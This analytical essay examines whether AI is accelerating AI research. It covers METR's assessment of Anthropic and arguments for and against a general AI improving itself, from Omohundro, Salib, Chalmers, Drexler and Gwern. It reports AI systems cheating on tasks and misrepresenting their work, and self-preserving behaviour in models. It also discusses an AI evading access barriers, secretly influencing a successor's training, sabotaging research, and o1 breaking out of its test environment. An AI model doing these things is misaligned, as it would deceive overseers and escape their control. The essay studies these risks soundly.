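The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, working the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR saw the scores of unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

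METR measured AI progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

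The data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that newer, unreleased models rule this out. METR said more cautiously that these models made a lasting change look more plausible. It also pointed out that Anthropic's progress had been rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

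Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were less sure how far the gains extend to open-ended work, whose results are harder to grade.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

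The rise in scores can't show how much of the outside effort AI supplies, because progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A new technique can evidently speed up progress about as much as AI labour seems to have done in 2026.

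METR had evidence on causes beyond benchmark scores, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders can examine at least part of the case that progress has sped up, but they have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement about how much AI contributed.

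METR's other findings that day do not suggest that it went easy on Anthropic, though it acknowledged that its future access to AI companies could depend on their goodwill. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of that report, and said it was plausible that the overall factor was above 2.

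The speed-up came mainly from AI helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR's estimate is roughly right, non-autonomous AI has already nearly doubled the pace at which one company improves its models.

### Why twelve times the output might only double the pace

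A twelvefold gain in personal output may be compatible with a twofold gain in pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, connects the two in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first is that models improve both because software gets better and because companies use more computing power to train them.

1. *Software must speed up by more than the total.* Let *s* be the fraction of past progress that came from software. If training compute keeps growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. If *s* is between a half and two thirds, this is 2.5 to 3 times, which matches Cotra's estimate. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra continues with 2 to 3.
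2. *Researchers must speed up by more than software.* They need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in software rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. *The help has to keep growing.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to stay at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the requirement at about 10 times.

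The result is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, though both numbers are very rough. Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is worth more than a team ten times the size, because people in a large team duplicate work and wait for one another.

Kwa's conversion gives a less extreme result. In its formula, the speed of R&D rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain in output makes R&D about 1.8 times as fast, and a 3.5-fold gain is enough to double it. The formula has no equivalent of Cotra's first and third steps, so the same doubling could mean that researchers get 3.5 times as much done or 10 times as much. The difference matters because if it took a tenfold gain to double the pace once, doubling it again would take an even larger improvement in AI.

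### Signs outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research in general, the effect should appear in public records of discoveries. METR looked for it in August 2026 and found mixed evidence. Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. For example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 flaws disclosed by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. But attackers' known use of flaws rose much less, and at least some of the newly found flaws were minor.

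METR judged that mathematics had sped up "somewhat", though this was harder to measure. In 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, which METR considered weak evidence of a faster pace. The number of new papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that doesn't measure how much new mathematics the papers contain.

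Records of the work most similar to AI research showed no clear change. METR examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms better or faster, including the chess program Stockfish and a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI made five of the contest's contributions, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

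METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI does so well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent more money looking for security flaws. AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, which would explain how progress could speed up inside Anthropic but not in public contests. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model will help with building leading language models, so outsiders don't get the same help. Still, the public record is a reason for caution about how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, and outsiders currently have limited ways to check what happens inside the companies.

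### What people still do

At Anthropic, people do most of the work of choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end. According to one employee, "humans have ideas" and the models then implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

Faster execution makes some of the remaining work harder. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff have many more ideas than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer helps with the code, and Anthropic's test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures. But people also have to check the AI itself, because today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, as Chan and colleagues point out.

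People also decide how much computing power each project gets, when to start a large training run and whether to release the finished model. AI can take over these decisions only if the company gives it the authority, even if it would set a better research budget than any manager. By contrast, AI may take over choosing problems and judging results by becoming good at them, and it is already getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation.

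## Would a general AI set out to improve itself?

People at AI companies still decide which research their models do. The common claim is that a general AI would eventually start improving itself without waiting for them to decide. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

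The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observes in *The Singularity* that someone who is able to do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. For an AI that might improve itself, the most important circumstance is access, which includes chips, its own code and weights, and someone's permission. The claim that a general AI would set out to improve itself therefore depends on ability, motive and access, and the case for ability is much stronger than the case for the other two.

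### Ability

AI research is an intellectual task, so a general AI can do it by definition. An AI that only matched the average person would not qualify as general, because the average person can't improve a language model.

Chalmers starts from that lower level, and so needs a longer argument:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which Chalmers calls AI+.
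3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each step holds "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war or unwillingness.

The second step assumes that the first human-level AI will come from an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and developers have been doing both for years.

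People could carry out this step themselves by extending the method, without any work from the AI. Machines take over only in the third step, where Chalmers follows Good in arguing that an AI+ that is better than its makers at design can make something better than itself. That step depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never get much past 20%.

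### Why brains are a poor guide

People are generally intelligent, and they haven't redesigned their own brains. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Mind Matters (2018), made a version of this objection. He said that of the billions of human brains that have come and gone, none has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself.

Past failures show that a problem is hard, but the same reasoning would have ruled out powered flight in 1900. The words "on its own" also matter, because nobody builds a language model alone and a general AI wouldn't have to either. It could use the papers, tools and earlier models that human researchers use, and work alongside many copies of itself. Chollet also complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as something that individual agents have. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the Machine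 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could not see what the word "individual" added to this complaint.

The physicist David Deutsch asked why AI should be special when the world already has billions of people. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections and replies, answers that being digital is itself a large advantage, because software can run faster, copy itself and coordinate its goals.

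Copying matters most for self-improvement. Programmers routinely copy software, change one part, run both versions on the same problem and discard the worse one, which a neuroscientist cannot do with her own brain. A reader commenting on a draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that an AI could run slightly different versions of itself on the same input from the same starting state. This would remove the uncontrolled variation that makes experiments on human thinking difficult. AIDE² has already used a simple form of trial and error on an agent's code, discarding most of its rewrites.

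### Opaque even to itself

A better objection is that being able to copy a neural network doesn't mean understanding it. Its abilities lie in its weights, and the network has no special insight into what they do. A person with a perfect scan of her own brain would still not know which connections to change. When researchers let language models edit their own weights, the largest model found some useful changes, but a smaller one cut its own accuracy to zero.

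A general AI could improve itself the way people improve language models. The people who make these models can't read the weights, but they keep making better models by changing the training code, the data or the tests, training a new network, and seeing whether it does better. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* suggests that a future AI might also learn to read its weights, or might design a more comprehensible kind of AI to replace itself, but neither is necessary. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophical paper on the goals of advanced AI, notes that researchers once debated whether self-improvement was technically viable, but that advances in language models have made it "increasingly feasible".

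Opacity therefore makes it hard for an AI to modify itself directly, but it can still build a successor. Training a new network is expensive, though, and its maker can't be sure what goals the network will end up with. Human developers already have this second problem, and so would an AI that cared about its own goals.

### Omohundro's reason to improve

The standard argument that an AI would want to improve itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on general AI:

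1. An intelligent system takes the actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Some of those actions would change its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes it faster, or better at learning, helps with everything it does afterwards.
4. So a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself.

The goal can be quite modest. The *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of the conference presentation, gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. Better algorithms win more games, so the robot has a reason to seek them. It also has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computers. Nobody has to program in these "drives". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the point but adds that the drives follow from rational pursuit of a goal, and not every AI system pursues one.

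Even when a system has a goal, how strong a reason it has to improve itself depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose a system could become 10% more productive by stopping work for a while to improve itself. The pause is worthwhile only if it takes less than one eleventh of the time available. That is about five and a half minutes for a task due in an hour, and almost eleven months for a goal with ten years to run. Omohundro describes the benefit as "better performance forever", which is a strong reason only for a system that will still be pursuing its goal next year.

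The argument also has little direct evidence behind it. Another reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft complained that its section on the drives built "a lot of speculation on little evidence". Later experiments found some self-preserving behaviour in language models. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that this most likely comes from training data full of human self-preservation, rather than from the models working out that they need to survive. An urge to self-improve could arise the same way. Omohundro noted in 2008 that people, presumably Americans, were spending $8 billion a year on improving themselves, and self-improvement books are probably in the training data. But a habit picked up from human writing would be a much less dependable motive than the one Omohundro describes.

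### Salib's reason to refuse

Peter Salib, a law professor, accepts most of this reasoning about goals and draws the opposite conclusion. People have reason to fear an AI that is more capable than they are and doesn't share their goals. An AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor, argues Salib (2024) in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. ("Fear" and "want" are shorthand here for how a system acts. Salib's argument doesn't need it to have feelings.)

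Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI learns to make them by bending metal. It may come to value the bending itself. Now suppose the AI trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor finds that casting metal makes more paper clips and comes to value casting. The company gets more paper clips, but a more powerful rival is now using up the metal that the first AI wants to bend, so by its own priorities the first AI would have done better not to build the successor.

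The example depends on *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with reward in training. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value keys.

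Self-modification doesn't avoid the problem. In a shorter version of the paper, posted on the Alignment Forum, Salib argues that an AI whose values drifted while it was changing itself would want to keep the new values. It would probably need to understand its own weights well enough to foresee the drift and stop in time. Exact copies would at least begin with the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy is a competitor. Faster hardware is the safest improvement, though building it could take a chip factory, which people would notice.

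Whether an AI would set out to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving a successor its own goals.

- If it recognises the danger first, it waits until it can pass on its goals.
- If it can improve itself first, it goes ahead at once. It pauses only if it sees the danger before it has learned to pass on its goals.
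- If it can pass on its goals first, it has no reason to wait at all.

Salib thinks the first case is by far the most likely. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human level for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". On Lawfare's podcast, Salib made the more modest claim that the danger would be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

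Omohundro had already seen the problem. The 2008 talk warns that a small change to a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, and so predicts that it would study itself closely before changing anything. The two arguments differ mainly over how the gain compares with the risk. Suppose that a successor with the same goals would achieve *k* times as much as the current AI, that one with different goals would achieve nothing the current AI values, and that the chance of the goals matching is *p*. Building the successor is then worthwhile if

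*p* × *k* > 1.

A chance of just over 10% is enough if the successor would be ten times as effective, but the chance has to be about 91% if it would be only 10% better. It has to be higher still if the successor might destroy its maker's work rather than just neglect it.

This comparison weakens Salib's case in one respect, because it assumes that the AI can keep what it has. Salib expects people to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI facing replacement by a model with unknown goals might reasonably prefer to take its chances on a successor of its own. (Salib thinks it might instead sabotage the human research.)

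Many improvements also carry little risk to the AI's goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrote the code around a model without changing its weights. Salib's argument applies best to training a new model, which probably brings the largest gains. Even then, it implies only a delay, since the AI would go ahead once it knew how to pass on its goals.

One willing AI might also be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle to one, partly because an AI+ might see that creating successors was against its interests. This obstacle would disappear if the very first AI+ strongly valued creating more capable ones, but if such an AI came later, the others might be able to restrain it.

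### If the system has no lasting goals

Omohundro and Salib both assume a system with goals that outlast its current task, and neither argument works without that assumption. A system without such goals gains nothing from being more capable next year, so it has no reason to start improving itself. It also has no reason to refuse a request to build a successor, because it has no lasting goals that the successor might not share.

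A system like this could still be a very good researcher. It would need to pursue an aim throughout a project, perhaps for months, but the aim could come with the assignment and end with it. Chalmers considers AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks without goals of its own, and expects any explosion involving it to be "correspondingly limited". He doesn't explain why AI that is given its goals would be much worse at designing AI. He is more persuasive in arguing that such an arrangement may not last, because someone will probably build AI with lasting goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that people might deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation, some because they would be happy to see it replace humanity, and others because they want a more human-like companion.

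### Access

A general AI would begin as a file of weights on computers that belong to someone else. Running those weights doesn't let the model read or change them, because other software controls what it can access. To train a leading-edge successor, it would also need a company to let it use a great many chips. Chalmers treats such limits as a kind of defeater, something that stops a system from using a capacity it has, but he admits that the line between having an unusable capacity and lacking the capacity is blurry. An AI without chips to train on might fall on either side.

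Omohundro doubted that restrictions would hold for long. He argued that if changing itself served its goals, an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If it were forbidden to edit its own code, it might write a separate program to do so. He thought that people trying to block every such route would keep facing new ones and eventually fail.

A general AI could plausibly set out to improve itself in small ways. Saving notes or writing a better tool takes very little computing power, and an agent with ordinary permission to write code can already do both. A secret training run would be much harder, because whoever pays for the chips would probably notice they were in use. An AI already writing the code for an approved run would have a better opportunity, because it could try to influence the next model without needing its own chips.

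A general AI may not need to get around the barriers, though, because people keep removing them. An Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the company's computers so that it could find out why training jobs were crashing. Academic researchers gave a language model access to its own weights to see what it would do. Companies have a commercial reason to keep widening access as long as the results are useful, so a general AI may get most of what it needs with permission.

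### How much "eventually" claims

Almost nothing could refute the claim that a general AI would eventually improve itself, because the claim has no time limit. Even if the chance of self-improvement were only 5% in any year, it would be 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. Someone who thinks it unlikely in any given year can therefore agree that it will probably happen eventually. Chalmers does set time limits, but his "soon after" means "within decades", whereas an intelligence explosion compresses years of progress into months. The claim also sets no minimum size for the improvement, so a general AI that got slightly better at chess by rewriting its own notes would satisfy it.

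Motive is the most uncertain of the three requirements, but an AI doesn't need its own motive if people direct it to improve AI, and AI companies already assign their models to AI research. Salib acknowledges that people might push AI past human level themselves, or run millions of human-level copies that are superhuman together. They might also use AI with no awareness of its own goals to improve other AI, which Salib calls "a serious danger" but sets aside because it isn't self-improvement in the classic sense. A company could use an AI this way even if the AI had no ambition to improve itself, unless the AI refused the work and the company could neither retrain it nor find another model that would accept.

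## Can a loop of AI tools run away when none of the tools acts on its own?

Even if no AI ever sets out to improve itself, AI companies would still want better models and give research work to the models they have. That might be enough to make AI progress "run away", meaning that it keeps speeding up from one generation of models to the next. This could happen even if people assigned every task and approved every training run.

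### The argument in steps

1. Developers want better AI.
2. They give some of the research to the AI they already have.
3. The results go into the next model.
4. The next model can do more of the research, or do it better.
5. Developers therefore give it more, and the cycle repeats.

In this argument, the companies supply the motive, and it is a strong one. The AI industry used to stand out for pursuing general intelligence, but Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it has lately converged on coding and AI research. According to a social media post reproduced in the introduction to Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown has ranked the ability to do AI research above making models that sell.

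Delegating research to AI is already normal. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using new models before the public can, and that each generation takes on tasks that used to need a person. Most of the doubt is about whether each model will be enough better at research than the last for the cycle to speed up.

The feedback comes from the process as a whole. With the same code and chips, an experiment would give the same result, and lead to the same next model, whether an engineer or a model decided to run it. Arms races escalate in a similar way, even though missiles have no goals of their own.

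METR (2026) asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", rather than using the disputed term "recursive self-improvement" in a technical sense. That seems the right question, because a loop with weak feedback would die out no matter who started it.

### One turn of the cycle

Say a company has a model, A, that tends to lose its way in long programming jobs. The company wants a new model, B, that doesn't. The work might go like this:

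| Task | What people do | What model A does |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Ask why long jobs fail | Reads failed attempts and suggests explanations |
| Make practice problems | Describe the skill they want and check a sample | Writes problems with automatic tests |
| Select training data | Set the standard | Grades documents and discards the poor ones |
| Run small trials | Choose which ideas get chips | Writes the code, restarts crashed runs and compares results |
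| Train model B | Approve the run | Watches for errors |
| Test model B | Decide whether it is good enough | Runs the tests and grades the answers |

The example is invented, but AI already does at least part of each job. One participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used his company's AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Selecting data also matters more than it might seem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples.

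Model A never changes, and the company could delete it once B was ready. But when the staff start work on model C, they can give B a whole series of trials to run, where they used to give A one script at a time. The feedback comes from B's greater ability to help with this work. If B had improved only at writing poetry, work on C would go no faster than work on B did.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He thinks of AI as a collection of services, meaning any tasks that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. He describes AI development as a set of services too, including inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected,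 so AI can take them over one by one. The result is the "systemic" kind of improvement, in which no system modifies itself.

Drexler also argues that a self-improving agent would be a detour. Putting all the skills of a research laboratory inside one agent doesn't make any of those skills simpler, and the agent would also have to manage itself. Software can also learn in one place and perform in another. The maker of a self-driving car can pool the experience of the whole fleet, train a better driving program and send it to every car, so no car needs to redesign its own. An AI that could improve itself could also do ordinary development work, so companies would probably use it for that first.

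Drexler expected many specialised systems. But by 2026 a single general language model could do most of the jobs in the table, which weakens his claim that a general agent would be much harder to build. The case for the loop is unaffected, because a general model can do one job and stop.

Drexler also argues that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, then in the limit it can take over all the tasks of AI research. This claim is shakier. He considers it "relatively uncontroversial", but many people would dispute it. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of work that AI can't yet do. In that case, AI could master every task that AI research involves today and people would still have work to do.

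Drexler's main prediction also doesn't imply a runaway. He expects automation to raise the amount of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", but a runaway requires AI progress per year to speed up. If ten people with AI tools do in a year what a thousand people used to do, progress per person has risen a hundredfold while progress per year hasn't changed.

### Delegation by degrees

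In the blog post *AIs accelerating AI research*, Cotra (2023) expected researchers to give each generation of models whatever work it could usefully do. Each generation would be able to do more than the last, and so would speed up the work on its successor by more. If nothing blocked the process, AI would eventually do all the research, but there would be no single day on which it took over. The common claim suggests instead that people do all the AI research until they build a general AI, which then does all of it. Cotra calls a version of this picture "probably too all-or-nothing".

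Cotra had little evidence in April 2023. GPT-4 was new, and she relied on anecdotes, such as one about a researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down. Since then, at least one company has moved a long way in the direction she described. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and engineering with only high-level supervision.

If Cotra is right, waiting for a general AI that decides to improve itself would be a mistake, because much of the acceleration could happen before one exists. Drexler complains that people have been complacent about AI because they assume an explosion requires such an agent. The gradual picture has since become common. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) says many people in AI and AI safety now believe that AI will automate most of the work of building AI, and that the feedback will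 greatly speed up progress.

Still, a loop that starts gradually may also level off gradually. Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before AI could do all the research and how much after.

### Tools have always built better tools

Computers have helped to design faster computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 essay by Naam that makes this point about Intel. Intel's engineers used computers to design its next chips, and the faster computers built with those chips could run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work. Naam counted Intel's people and machines together as a self-improving superintelligence, and noted that Intel's growth, like Google's, had slowed as it got bigger.

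A company's growth is a poor measure of how fast its technology improves, though, and chips themselves improved much faster. According to a post from CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computing power grew 60% a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. That is extraordinary, but the rate was fairly steady. The post adds that this progress has not fundamentally changed human life.

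How well this history applies to AI depends on how much of the work each tool takes over. Faster computers finished Intel's simulations sooner, but Intel still needed hundreds of people for each design. The Theano library automated the calculus of neural networks and left the rest of the work to researchers. An AI that can do a researcher's job is different. A company can run as many copies as it has chips for, so improving the tool also enlarges the workforce.

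By this standard, the AI of 2026 is somewhere between a design program and a colleague. If AI never does much more than a quarter of the work, Intel will have been a good comparison. The comparison gets weaker as AI's share rises, because no earlier tool came close to doing the whole job.

Vinding also objects that even with a million times as many agents writing software, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as the supply of chips and energy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically the same as asking whether the economy can. This goes too far, since a company can write better training code this month without the rest of the economy growing. He may well be right that chips would become the limit, but they would limit an AI that worked on its own initiative just as much.

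Naam's 2026 essay is more precise than his old comparison with Intel. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, partly because progress gets harder as it goes on. He doubts that even *fully autonomous* self-improvement would run away, so his objection is about the strength of the feedback, whether or not the tools act on their own.

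### Intelligence that depends on a civilisation

François Chollet objects in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that a mind can't do much alone. He argues that intelligence depends on its situation, and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, our environment currently limits what we can do more than our brains do, and most human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in our civilisation. Crivello reproduces these main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

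This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that sits in a sealed room and thinks its way to superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a loop of AI tools. The tools work inside a company that has chips, code libraries, published research and thousands of staff, all of which are part of the civilisation that Chollet says makes us intelligent. If intelligence belongs mostly to the surrounding system, we should watch how that system improves.

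Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish the intelligence of an individual from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology. The human brain has changed little since people lived without writing, so most of what we have gained since then is techne. A company that automates its research also adds to its techne, whether or not any part of the company counts as intelligent.

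MIRI's reply to Chollet points out that computers had just become much better at Go in a short time, without anything like a seed AI. This supports the idea that rapid progress doesn't need a system that redesigns itself, but a jump in one game is not the same as a loop that keeps accelerating.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem only makes the trivial point that no method can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem. AI research problems aren't random, and a solution to one often helps with others. Patel gives the example of the transformer, a network design that researchers invented for translation and later found was also good at predicting text and generating images.

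What survives of Chollet's argument is the point about the environment. If experiments are slow or chips are scarce, faster thinking won't help much.

### Which "self" improves?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound builds into a howl. Agents that run on the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, so the loop needs variety and some outside signal. He cites a technical paper's point that anyone who builds such a loop is betting that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgement.

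A loop of AI tools may have no "self", and the argument doesn't depend on one. The loop also isn't closed, because people bring in new questions, new tests and their own opinions of the results. Salvaggio's warning therefore applies mainly to AI that runs without human input.

His best evidence is about this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from other people's unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, without showing them the papers. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had clearly failed. Agents like these can't run a research project, but they could still do most of the jobs in the table, where people choose the ideas and decide when to drop them. If agents don't get better at this kind of judgement, the share of research that people can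 hand over will stop growing.

Patel is more optimistic about finding signals that can replace human judgement. He argues that AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A critic he quotes, Cindy Wu, replies that defining good measures is most of the work of building general AI. Both seem partly right. Predicting unseen text is an excellent test of pre-training and costs little to run, but a company can't use it to decide which question to investigate next.

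### The work between the tasks

Even if AI can do every task that people write down, some of the work is never written down. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised this in response to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does. He warns that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither is the same as faster progress, let alone an explosion. He predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, and that people will do the "interstitial tasks" in between, which are essential but hard to define. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are any better off.

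This is probably the most serious objection to the argument in steps, because it casts doubt on the assumption that a better model will do a larger share of the research. But AI has already taken over some work that people used to do. Reading the logs of a failed experiment and deciding what to change was once a job for whoever was in charge. AIDE², the system that spent eight days rewriting a research agent, did this without any staff involved. Nobody knows how much of the remaining work AI will be able to take over, or how much the rest would slow the research down.

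Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that friction will keep the process from running away, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. This would weaken the feedback, perhaps by a lot. Making the agents autonomous wouldn't obviously solve the problem, since agents that assign themselves work can also duplicate it.

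### Will the tools stay tools?

So far the tools have followed instructions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could stay that way. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no goal of getting anyone to a destination.

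Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line of a program. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the answer for a person to use or ignore, whereas an agent carries it out. He thought a general AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful and much safer.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern replies that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs, for two reasons. The economic reason is that people are slow. A trading firm that has a person check every trade will lose to one that doesn't. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. As the programs improved, human mistakes began to lose games, and people mostly just prepared the openings.

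Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run next, or how long to think about a question will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent can tell when it should only give advice. For a company, it also matters whether the agent pursues the company's aims, because the company gains nothing from giving extra options to an agent with different aims.

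*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the tool itself. If an AI company asked a model how to speed up its research, the model might correctly recommend that the company stop checking its experiments. The model would need no ambition to recommend this, and the managers might well agree.

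Gwern was right that AI tools would move from giving advice to taking action. When Claude found out why Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, it ran the tests itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies make their models act more like agents because users want this and it is good business. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model once broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. These systems are agents in Gwern's sense, but they are still non-autonomous because each was working on a task that someone had given it.

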